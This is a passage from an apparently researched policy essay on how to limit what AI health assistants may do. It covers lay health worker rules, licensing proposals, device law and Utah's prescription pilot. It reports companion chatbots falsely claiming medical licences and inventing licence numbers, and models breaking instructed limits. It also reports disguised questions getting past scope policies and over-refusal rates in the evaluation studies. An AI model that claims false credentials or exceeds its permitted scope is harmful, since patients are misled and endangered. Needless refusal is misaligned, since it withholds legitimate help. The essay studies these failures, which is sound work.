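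White's newsroom, Spotlight PA, then ran a similar test on other popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description to create one, then reported made-up symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when asked.

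The reporter set out to find a doctor character, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet one. It also did not cover the health assistants from OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon. But it does show that compliance with this kind of rule is easy to check. The reporter needed only an account on each site and a way to look up a licence number, whereas judging the quality of the diagnoses would have required a doctor.

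False titles are also common on products meant for health. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots from September 2024. The names or descriptions of 59% presented them as medical experts, such as doctors, therapists or nurses. None was approved as a medical device in the EU, the United States or Australia.

### Intended purpose in the United States

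The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Act also excluded software that supports a health professional's decisions, if the professional can check the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely on it.

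In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if its maker sells it only for wellness and makes no medical claims. Software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options can also avoid regulation in some cases where only one option makes clinical sense.

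Neither change helps the man with the pill much. A wellness product can tell him that walking is good for most people, but he asked about a side effect of a drug for a disease. The decision-support exclusion covers advice to his doctor, not to him. Software whose maker intended it to answer his question would therefore probably be a device, and the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper has not changed that.

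The word "intended" leaves a large gap, because OpenAI and Microsoft can disclaim diagnosis and treatment while people still ask their assistants about symptoms. Bressman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI models by April, partly because of the exclusions and partly because companies work hard to avoid the device label. Bressman also thinks the device framework fits these systems badly. It suits a program that reads one kind of scan, because its accuracy can be measured on a fixed set of tasks, but a general chatbot may interpret a lab result, comment on a dose and explain a diet within a few minutes.

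### The European role ladder

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether a product is a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a flat wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly but a medical device when a doctor uses it to hold down a tongue. To determine when a chatbot for stroke survivors becomes a device, they sort chatbots into four roles by how much clinical authority each role carries. This is the closest thing in device law to a scope of practice. The table gives replies to the pill question based on these roles.

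| Role | What the chatbot does | A reply about the pill | Likely status in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Shows stored facts without interpreting them | "Your record lists one tablet each morning." | Not a device |
| Educator | Explains general health information | "Some blood pressure medicines can cause dizziness." | Usually not a device |
| Coach | Encourages healthy behaviour | "Regular walks are good for most people." | Not a device if the advice is about general wellbeing |
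| Clinical expert | Applies medical knowledge to the user's own case | "Your dizziness will pass, so keep taking them." | A device, generally in Class IIa or higher |

The class determines how much the maker has to prove. Makers of Class I devices certify the products themselves. Makers of devices in Class IIa and above need clinical evidence, a quality management system and a review by an outside body, and the requirements get stricter as the possible harm gets worse. Devices in these higher classes also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk devices don't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

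A chatbot that moves between roles gets the status of its most consequential one. Marsfeldt and colleagues think an occasional stray reply wouldn't change that status, but repeated replies outside the stated purpose could lead regulators to reconsider it. They also think the product's name matters little. A chatbot sold as an "AI doctor" may be only an educator if it gives just general information, and one with a modest name may be acting as a clinical expert. In California, by contrast, the name could be enough to break the law, even though the advice would not be.

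A small change of wording can move a reply from one of the table's four roles to another. Suppose a user asks whether to take his blood thinner in the morning. "According to your medical record you are supposed to take anticoagulants at noon" only retrieves a fact. "No, you are supposed to take that at noon" corrects his treatment, and Marsfeldt and colleagues think this could help make the chatbot a device. A regulator can defend the distinction because the second answer implies that the treatment is correct as well as the record, but the user is unlikely to notice the difference and would do the same thing after either answer.

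The rules on referral are more troubling. Encouraging people to see a clinician is not in itself a medical purpose, so any chatbot may do it. But a chatbot designed to assess a user's symptoms and send them to emergency care on that basis may be performing triage, which is medical. CHWs do the same when they check a child for danger signs. The EU rules could therefore regulate a careful assistant that asks about chest pain and acts on the answer, but not one that ends every reply with "see a doctor if you are worried". A developer who wants to avoid the cost of certification has a reason to build the second kind.

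Working under a clinician usually widens a lay health worker's scope, but a clinician's involvement can make a chatbot more likely to count as a medical device. Marsfeldt and colleagues advise assuming that a chatbot is a device if a hospital gives it to patients at discharge as part of their follow-up, even if it offers only general information. The same chatbot may not be a device if it is offered in an app store with no claims about a disease and no clinician involved.

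This is one research team's reading of the law, not a regulator's ruling. Two specialists in human–computer interaction wrote the first analysis, and four legal scholars corrected it over three rounds until everyone agreed. The team notes that different regulators may judge the same chatbot differently. Chatbots can still be certified. Prof. Valmed, which answers from a fixed library of approved documents, became the first certified in Class IIb.

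### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's approach most resembles a standing order. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company that markets its software as an AI doctor, in which the software renews existing prescriptions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically lets an AI program handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to step in.

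The permission is narrow. Press reports at the launch said the software could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, mostly for long-term conditions, but not painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they went through. After that, the software could renew drugs in that class without a doctor's prior approval.

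According to Tanner, the pilot was still in its first stage in early November, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. So Doctronic's software does not yet have the authority that made the pilot famous. For now it prepares decisions for a person to make, work that many clinics already let unlicensed staff do.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board nevertheless recommended suspending the pilot until there had been more discussion, because it considers a renewal a clinical decision that requires someone to reassess the patient. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board still wanted a halt. The board has a point. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Newsweek that renewals are relatively low-risk, but that a patient's blood tests might be a reason to change the drug or stop it. Similarly,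 if the man with the dizziness requests a renewal and nobody asks how he is feeling, he gets another three months of a dose that may be too high.

Some patients, however, run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. A pharmacist usually can't renew a prescription without a prescriber, and where prescribers are scarce, the wait may outlast the patient's supply. Missing a month of blood pressure medicine is also a risk, and the board's recommendation doesn't remove it. Whether the software is safer than waiting depends on which questions patients must answer before a renewal and how often the reviewing practitioners overrule the software. Utah could learn the overrule rate from the current stage, and publishing it would do more to settle the argument than further statements.

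*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that Legion, Nolla and August AI also have pilots now, and that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

The legal basis is still in doubt. Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman replies that the software meets the FDA's definition of a device. He also points to a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, which would hardly be necessary if they already could. If the FDA changed its position, Utah's waiver of state law might not protect the companies.

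### Words, claims and acts

Each of these laws applies to a different part of a bad answer. Suppose an assistant tells the man, "I'm a licensed doctor. Your dose is too high, so take half." In California only the first sentence breaks the law, so the licensing board would have no case if the company removed it, though the advice would be just as risky. Under device law, the second sentence matters mainly as evidence of what the maker intended the product to do. One such reply probably wouldn't be enough evidence in the EU, and in the United States the company could point to its terms of service. Doctronic's permission covers only renewals, so its software would have no authority to change the dose.

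Laws that restrict particular words are the easiest to enforce, because anyone can search a set of conversations for a phrase like "licensed doctor". Laws that restrict claims take more work, because an investigator has to read the advertising and the product together and decide what they imply. Laws that restrict acts are the hardest to enforce. To show that a company offered therapy in Illinois, the state would have to decide whether a conversation was meant to improve someone's mental health, which is also the purpose of many ordinary conversations.

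The people who can enforce these laws also differ in what they can find out. Licensing boards and state agencies mostly depend on complaints, news stories or their own test conversations. Device regulators learn a lot about a product if its maker applies for approval, but little otherwise. In Vermont and Tennessee a user can sue, but a user who got bad advice may not know it was bad. A professional who has to approve the AI's work can catch a mistake before it affects the patient. Illinois, Colorado and Vermont require this approval when a clinician uses AI to draft treatment recommendations. Utah's pilot requires it for every renewal, but only during the first stage.

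## Is a lay health worker a better model for AI than a doctor?

Existing laws mostly forbid an AI health assistant from saying, claiming or doing particular things. Unlike a nurse's or CHW's scope of practice, they don't list what it may do, and even Utah's pilot permits only one task. Since late 2025, several groups have proposed ways to give AI a scope of its own. Nearly all started from the licensed clinician rather than the lay health worker.

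### Licences for AI

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that a licence would suit generative AI better than device approval because the technology does too many things. They compare it most closely to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who sees patients but often works under an agreement with a doctor. In April 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in the medical journal JAMA for AI that plans and acts without supervision. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, later interviewed Bergman and Bressman about both plans.

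The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model state bill that would license companies to treat patients through AI. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa this year, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among conservative state lawmakers, has a draft on its website with nearly the same text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

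In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA considers testing AI partly the way medicine tests its trainees, but it stays within device regulation and has not proposed a licence.

| Arrangement | Who grants the scope | On what evidence | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman's licensing plan | Ideally a federal digital licensing board | Exams, a supervised pilot in an accredited health system, yearly retests | Supervising clinician and institution for riskier functions; developer where the AI works more independently |
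| Bergman's licensing plan | A new federal office certifies competence; states regulate scope | Exam scores at or above the human median, then a period of reviewed cases | The institution that deploys it carries much of the responsibility |
| Cicero and ALEC bills | Head of the state's licensing division | Performance at least as good as a reasonably prudent human provider's, usually over two years | The licensed company, with some damages capped at first |
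| FDA discussion paper | FDA, for a finished product with a stated purpose | Benchmark tests, then checks in realistic or real clinical use | Left to existing law |
| CHW doing a nursing task in Ohio | A registered nurse | The nurse's check of the task, the CHW's training and the patient | The nurse answers for the delegation; the CHW can lose her certificate |

Bressman's plan is more cautious than the word "licence" suggests. In a table reproduced by Penn LDI, the licence specifies which functions the AI may perform, which patients it may serve and how independently it may act. A hospital could then set narrower limits, just as it decides which procedures a surgeon may perform there.

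In *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, Trang (2025) says the licence would attach to the developer's base model. This is a weakness, because one base model can run both a hospital's discharge tool and a general chatbot, with different instructions and patient records. The model could keep to its limits in one and exceed them in the other. The FDA paper proposes evaluating the finished product instead, which makes more sense for checking what patients are told.

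Bergman describes an AI in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI must first match the median human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. The leading models would almost certainly pass, so the supervised period that follows would have to screen out most of the unsuitable systems. The AI then gets a licence to perform certain tasks in that clinic for a year or two. It might take histories and recommend next steps but leave prescribing to a clinician. When a case looks serious or falls outside its scope, it hands the patient to a person.

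Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, liked the flexibility of Bressman's idea but questioned whether anyone could build a board with the expertise to judge AI, even though medical boards know how to license clinicians. They also called liability for the AI's mistakes a "thorny question", although Bressman's plan assigns it.

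### The most permissive bill

A CHW may usually do only what her list or protocol permits, whereas Cicero's bill would let a licensed AI company do anything that the bill and the company's licence don't prohibit. Each act would still have to fit the system's tested specifications and meet the standard of care. To narrow that scope by a general rule, a state official would need the support of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board and written findings that the restriction addresses a real safety risk in the least restrictive way.

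The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the application needed an ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would get a temporary licence for up to 90 more days by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. An AI could therefore start treating patients before an understaffed agency had decided on the application.

The bill also exempts AI that analyses a patient's own data and suggests treatments, as long as the condition is chronic and non-critical and the user is expected to decide what to do. If the man with the blood pressure pill asks about his dizziness, and an assistant suggests that he halve the dose but leaves the choice to him, the company probably wouldn't need a licence. A lay health worker who made the same suggestion would clearly breach most scopes of practice. So although the bill covers AI doctors in detail, it could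 change little for consumer health assistants.

### The FDA's two axes

The FDA paper sorts software functions by what they do and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong answer. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The consequences range from limited to severe.

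Software that only gives advice can still rank as high-risk on this grid. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital ranks high. These examples come from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved.

For the pill question, "some blood pressure medicines cause dizziness" gives information, while "stop taking it until you've seen someone" tells him what to do. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the second answer less directive. A conversation can also start with the general statement and reach the instruction five messages later. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering this drift, and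 whether advice to patients is riskier than advice to professionals because patients are less able to check it.

The paper proposes ten kinds of benchmark. Some resemble medical exams, with questions about guidelines, drug interactions and doses. Others are closer to what a CHW's supervisor would want to know. One tests whether the system stays within its scope when users pressure or manipulate it, and also counts over-refusal as a failure. Another tests whether it recognises emergencies in time, and counts sending everyone to the emergency department as harm. After these tests, a developer might run the system silently alongside real care, use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or conduct a full study.

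The FDA asked for comments on its discussion paper by 19 October and has not made any policy based on it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The law firm also notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify which generative AI functions count as devices. A company that says its product doesn't diagnose might therefore never have to take the tests.

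No one knows what the pass mark should be, either. Tanner reported that Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asked whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or whether 80% or 70% would be, and said, "We don't know the answer."

### The case for the lay-worker model

A doctor's licence is broad. It rests on the assumption that someone who has passed hard exams and spent years in supervised training can be trusted with cases they were never examined on. That assumption works tolerably well for people but is less safe for a language model, which may explain a rare disease correctly and then answer a simple question differently when the user rephrases it. The FDA paper accounts for this by testing repeated runs and paraphrases separately from clinical knowledge.

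A community health worker's (CHW's) scope of practice depends less on trust in general ability than a doctor's does. Ohio considers whether a particular CHW can safely do a particular task for a particular patient, and WHO considers how strong the evidence is for each task and purpose. Someone could test an AI separately on explaining common side effects and on telling users whether to stop a medicine, and permit one task without the other.

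The duty to refer is also more central to a CHW's job than to a doctor's. A doctor may reasonably try to manage most problems before referring, but a CHW who sees a danger sign in a child must refer them. An AI assistant used at home needs a similar rule, because it often knows little about the user and can't examine them.

The two models differ most in supervision. A trainee doctor's supervision is meant to end. Cicero's bill likewise lets a company apply to move from supervised to fully autonomous practice once its safety data match human benchmarks. But a CHW with twenty years' experience still has a supervisor, at least where the programme works as designed. Ongoing supervision fits AI better, since the developer may replace the model next month with one that behaves differently. Bressman and Bergman do include continued monitoring, so this is partly a difference of emphasis.

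The lay worker also claims less authority. Cicero's bill would have a fully autonomous system tell patients, "You are receiving care from an Autonomous AI Provider licensed by" the state. The notice is accurate and discloses that there is no routine human oversight, but some patients will take it as an official endorsement. A CHW gains trust by being known in the community and saying plainly what she can't do.

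Some of these features can go into a clinician-style law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that Utah officials posted on 24 November. The bill would create a class of "directive" AI, which acts before a clinician reviews the case but only under an approved written protocol, an arrangement close to a standing order. This class would sit between AI that only assists a clinician and AI that diagnoses or prescribes without meaningful review.

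### Where the comparison breaks down

A community health worker's limits largely reflect short training. Nobody expects 160 hours of classes to prepare her to adjust blood pressure medicine. An AI health assistant may know more pharmacology than the nurse or doctor supervising it, so lack of training is often a bad reason to limit it. Better reasons are that it lacks information about the patient, that a mistake would be serious, or that nobody has tested how it handles the task. A rule should state which reason applies, because each calls for different evidence before anyone relaxes the limit.

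The supervisor's job also has to change. A nurse can correct a CHW because the nurse knows more about nursing. If she knows less than the AI, she adds little by rereading its explanation of a drug. She can still examine the patient, notice errors in the records, take over referred cases and find out what happened to people afterwards. A writer at Bar-Ilan University similarly argues that a "human in the loop" is not enough unless someone has worked out what that human should do.

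A CHW can also see and touch the patient. She finds half of the DRC's 18 referral signs for sick children by asking questions, which an assistant can do too. For most of the others, the assistant needs a parent's description, a photograph or a video. A parent who has never seen severe chest indrawing may say the breathing looks normal. The AI version of the protocol therefore needs a rule for each sign the assistant can't check, such as asking for a video or sending the child to someone who can look.

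The CHW may also know the household, for example that the man with the dizziness lives alone or that his daughter has a car. An assistant with access to his medical records may know his kidney function and every drug he takes, which the CHW probably doesn't. But the assistant won't know that he can't get to the clinic unless he mentions it, so a duty to refer should include asking whether the person can go and checking later whether they did.

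An AI's errors can also reach far more people than a lay health worker's. A CHW in Neno, Malawi, who misremembers a cut-off affects 20 to 40 households. A fault that affected one in 100,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week would reach about 3,000 people. Ohio allows a task to be delegated only if doing it wrong would have minimal consequences. For an AI, that assessment has to cover the total harm to everyone who gets the same wrong answer, as well as the harm to one patient.

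Developers need to test an AI health assistant before release and again whenever the model changes, and someone has to be able to withdraw a permission everywhere at once. Withdrawing a permission is easier with AI than with people. Retraining a million accredited social health activists in India would take years, while a developer could correct an assistant for everyone in a day, although the correction might introduce a new fault.

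Ohio's limit of five community health workers per nurse can't carry over to an assistant with millions of users, because nobody can closely supervise every conversation. People can review samples and take over cases when the rules require it, but they need enough time to do both. A company could easily promise a human handover without having the staff to provide it.

Investigators also need to know which version of an assistant gave an answer. Cicero's bill would make companies keep a record of each version's logic for two years. It exempts parts they cannot access, such as another company's general-purpose language model, which in many assistants is the part an investigator would most want to examine.

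Finally, a CHW can lose her certificate, her job and her neighbours' trust. An AI has no livelihood to lose, so penalties have to fall on the developer or the organisation that deploys it. CHWs can also have a financial reason to exceed their scope. Volunteers in Nyalenda, Kenya, gave injections partly because their neighbours would pay for them. With an AI, the developer may have that incentive, because a product that answers everything may earn more than one that keeps referring people elsewhere.

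Both Bressman and colleagues and *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a recent article on misdiagnosis by AI, tie liability to how independently the AI works. A clinician who meaningfully reviews each answer shares the responsibility, and as that review disappears, more of the responsibility moves to the developer. This is fairer than making a nurse answer for a system she can't inspect. It also gives the developer a reason to keep risky tasks under clinician review.

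Such liability may be of little use if the company and its insurer can't cover the claims. Cicero's bill requires malpractice insurance that takes the number of patients into account, but the coverage it gives as an example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. If one fault harmed a thousand patients, the $3 million would come to $3,000 each, plus whatever the company could pay itself.

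The lay health worker is still the better starting point for an assistant that anyone can use at home. Such an assistant can't examine its users, often works without a clinician's supervision and may change without notice. Limiting it to a narrow list of tested tasks addresses these problems more directly than giving it a broad qualification. A licence makes more sense in Bergman's rural clinic, where the AI works alongside staff, serves a set group of patients and has an institution accountable for it.

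### Do tight limits withhold care?

Cicero argues that refusing to let AI treat people also does harm. Patients already wait for appointments or go without care, and strict rules may push them towards unregulated consumer apps. The institute also suspects doctors of protecting their income, and states in its bill that oversight should not serve the economic interests of the existing professions.

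The strongest argument against close supervision comes from *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which Emanuel wrote with the investor Vinod Khosla and others in August 2026. They argue that AI already equals or beats doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, they argue, adding the doctor makes the result worse.

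Suppose an AI is right in 999 of 1,000 cases and a doctor overrules it in ten. At least nine of the ten overruled answers were right, so the doctor can correct at most one mistake. In the rest of the ten, the doctor may replace a right answer with another good one or with a wrong one.

The paper relies heavily on simulated cases, and the cardiologist Eric Topol replied that AI's superiority in real medicine "remains unproven" (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Emanuel agrees that few of the studies took place in real clinics. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal, another author, runs a virtual primary care company. Even Wachter, who wrote the licensing proposal with Emanuel, has argued that doctors with AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

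The argument also assumes that the doctor and the AI have roughly the same information. A simulated case usually includes the important facts. At home, the man may not mention that he stands up too fast or has started a second medicine. A doctor who takes his blood pressure lying down and then standing has learned something the AI didn't know, so she isn't just overruling it. The paper gives a good reason not to make clinicians second-guess every routine answer, but referral is still necessary, and someone still needs to audit the results.

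CHW programmes offer better evidence that limits on lay workers can keep patients from getting care, because researchers have tested what happens when these workers do more. Bari, Sadruddin and colleagues reported one such trial, from Haripur, Pakistan, in The Lancet in 2011. Community workers gave oral amoxicillin at home to children with chest indrawing, in which the chest draws inwards as the child breathes. Workers in the comparison areas followed the standard rule, giving one dose of another antibiotic and referring the child. Treatment failed in 9% of the children treated at home and 18% of those in the comparison areas. The DRC's protocol still requires workers to refer children with chest indrawing.

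Malaria treatment shows a larger effect on survival. In a randomised trial in Tigray, Ethiopia, reported by Kidane and Morrow in 2000, volunteer mothers taught their neighbours to recognise malaria and treat it promptly at home with chloroquine. Deaths among children under five were 40% lower than in communities without the programme, so more children would have died under a rule that made those families travel for every dose. Nobody should copy the programme exactly today, because chloroquine has lost much of its value against the deadliest malaria parasite and CHWs now have rapid tests.

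Both trials expanded what lay people could do by adding a particular drug for a particular set of signs. They support widening access by adding to the list of permitted tasks, but they didn't show that a capable worker should set her own limits. Adding permitted tasks differs from Cicero's presumption that AI may act unless someone proves a risk.

The American Medical Association (AMA) takes nearly the opposite view to Cicero. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rules out AI in its full title. In June 2026, AMA delegates voted to seek laws under which AI tools would "be used at the direction of the treating physician", as quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). The resolution also directed the AMA to study licensing for autonomous AI. In Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, AMA chief executive John Whyte said that doctors have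 to stay in the loop and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

Most would not, but someone with chest pain in an emergency department has already reached care. The harder case is a man at home with a dizzy spell and no treating doctor. If the AMA's rule applied to consumer assistants, nobody could direct the tool for him, and it might not be allowed to answer. Doctors also have an income to protect, though that doesn't make their concerns about safety wrong.

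Nurses and doctors interviewed for *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents health workers, fear that hospitals will buy AI instead of hiring staff, especially in rural areas, and that companies will use Cicero's clause against "protectionism" to attack safe staffing rules. Michael Massey, a trainee family doctor, also expects fewer doctors to choose primary care. A cheap AI could therefore help patients this year but leave fewer clinicians to refer them to in five years. A state that widens an AI's scope has to watch whether the places that receive the AI's referrals keep their staff.

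The bill creates a provider–patient relationship, allows malpractice claims and lets the state revoke a licence, so Massey went too far in also saying that there didn't seem to be any accountability in it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects more precisely that the software itself takes on no professional duties, so it wants diagnoses, prescriptions and treatment recommendations to remain attributable to a licensed clinician. That would give patients a person to hold responsible, but where clinicians are scarce, it would also leave the shortage in place.

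Rules modelled on those for lay workers could still be protectionist. The Massachusetts rule bars community health workers from doing anything reserved for the licensed professions, so an AI scope modelled on it would copy those professions' boundaries, including any that exist mainly to protect them. Cicero is right to ask for written reasons for a restriction, but its bill presumes that a service is authorised, and permission to do something risky also needs a reason.

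WHO's middle grades are a better way to handle the dispute, because they let a programme try a task while measuring the results. A state could let an assistant tell some users with mild dizziness to keep taking their pills and contact the clinic within a week, then compare them with users whom the assistant only refers. If the first group had no more falls or emergency visits than the second, and more of them stayed on their medicine, the state would have good reason to add that advice to the assistant's scope.

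## Do AI health assistants keep to the limits they are given?

A trial that let an assistant tell users with mild dizziness to keep taking their pills would be worthless if the assistant also told some of them to halve the dose. The assistant would have to give only the advice it was permitted to give, recognize when dizziness was an emergency, and still answer everyone else. Researchers have tested each of these abilities since 2024, mostly separately and mostly on invented patients. Many of the results are for models that companies have since replaced.

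### Telling a model what it may not say

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) ran the most direct test of a limit on advice, and one of the oldest, in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They told each of two models from 2024, GPT-4 and Llama-3, that it was a support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. The instructions allowed it to offer information to support a professional's judgement, but not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. The researchers then asked about preventive care and emergencies such as cardiac arrest and anaphylaxis.

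Both models kept to the limit on preventive care, although Llama-3 sometimes briefly displayed forbidden advice before replacing it with an apology. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke the limit every time and Llama-3 did so in 52% of its answers. Giving the models 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates.

Much of the forbidden advice was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged all of it clinically appropriate, though their table shows Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for an opioid overdose, which would do nothing. The breaches were partly due to the instruction, which ruled out directives in an emergency but, unlike a CHW's duty to refer, gave no alternative. The officer in Ghana who gave a forbidden injection for a seizure was in a similar position.

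Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested a simpler limit by giving models written policies for 21 narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments. They then asked the models questions that the job covered, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions disguised to look relevant. These are some of the results in English.

| Model | Answered questions within the job | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
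|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% |

The first column shows over-refusal. GPT-4o mini refused about a third of the questions it was meant to answer, though it looks safe in the other two columns.

Adding a reminder to follow the original instructions after each question made Llama-3.3 refuse 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and it still answered 98% of the questions within its job. The same reminder made Gemma-3 refuse most of the questions it should have answered, so developers can't assume that a fix for one model will work on another.

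Even the best scores in this test don't show that a model would handle the pill question correctly. A model can easily tell a maths problem from a request for an appointment. Telling "some blood pressure medicines cause dizziness" from "your dizziness will pass" is harder because both are about the same subject, though only the second is individualised medical advice.

A test published in October 2026 came closer. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, studied three assistants that run on WhatsApp. One answers questions about children's hearing in South Africa, one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one screens people in India for a breathing rehabilitation programme. A language model played the patients, mixing languages and raising money worries in the ways local staff had seen in real conversations.

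The South African assistant's scope was close to a lay health worker's. It had to answer questions about ears and hearing, politely decline other topics, give no diagnosis or treatment advice, and refer emergencies without alarming people who had routine questions. The version built on ChatGPT stayed on topic in 84% of scenarios in the first round and in all of them by the third. A version built on MedGemma, an open medical model, improved from 74% to 97%.

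The team revised the assistants and added scenarios between rounds, so the rounds aren't strictly comparable. The authors also work for the organisations behind the assistants, the messaging platform or the testing firm, so they all have an interest in the method succeeding. Still, the results suggest that repeated testing and correction can teach an assistant to keep to a narrow subject.

### Disclaimers

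Many assistants use disclaimers to mark the limits of their advice, but not consistently. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, models from 2025 answered questions about low back pain. They included disclaimers in 83% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers to diagnostic questions that came with an image. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert included one in at least 84% of their text answers and in none of their image answers.

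Restoring the disclaimer would help only a little, because "Halve the dose, but I'm not a doctor" is still a treatment recommendation. A scoring scheme can still reward such wording. To get the top mark in one part of *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants, an assistant must keep a clear boundary between education and clinical judgement, for example by framing guidance as educational information. It must also warn about possible drug interactions and ask about allergies if the record lists none, which would help the man with the pill more than a disclaimer would.

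### Missed emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health's referrals in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published less than seven weeks after the product's release. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms. The assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 answers to clear emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

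Those 64 answers covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The team also tested the assistant on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and it had no misses in 128 answers.

In the asthma case, the assistant recognised a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing. It then concluded that the case was not an emergency, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A community health worker's list of danger signs doesn't allow the worker to recognise a sign and then discount it.

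Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the test's format explained some of the misses. They ran the same 60 descriptions through six general-purpose models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, instead of ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia, where they work. The table shows how often the models missed the emergencies.

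| Patient's message | Model's answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| Natural wording | One of four letters | 21% |
| Natural wording | Free text | 50% |

In every free-text answer counted as a miss, the assistant recommended same-day care, which the graders scored as the 24-to-48-hour level. Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present, but the test allowed only one message and one reply, so there was no way to follow up on that sign. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it.

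So neither 52% nor 17% measures how often an assistant misses emergencies in ordinary use. The asthma result is still worrying, because the patient had used his inhaler four times without relief, and someone in his position who is told to seek care "today" may wait for hours.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a banner in ChatGPT Health that links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. It appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. For one man, it appeared in all 16 versions of his message, but in none once the team added normal blood tests, which had no bearing on his risk. The written advice to him was steadier, and was always to see a professional within a day or two. The banner was also more reliable for someone who had no method in mind than for people who did.

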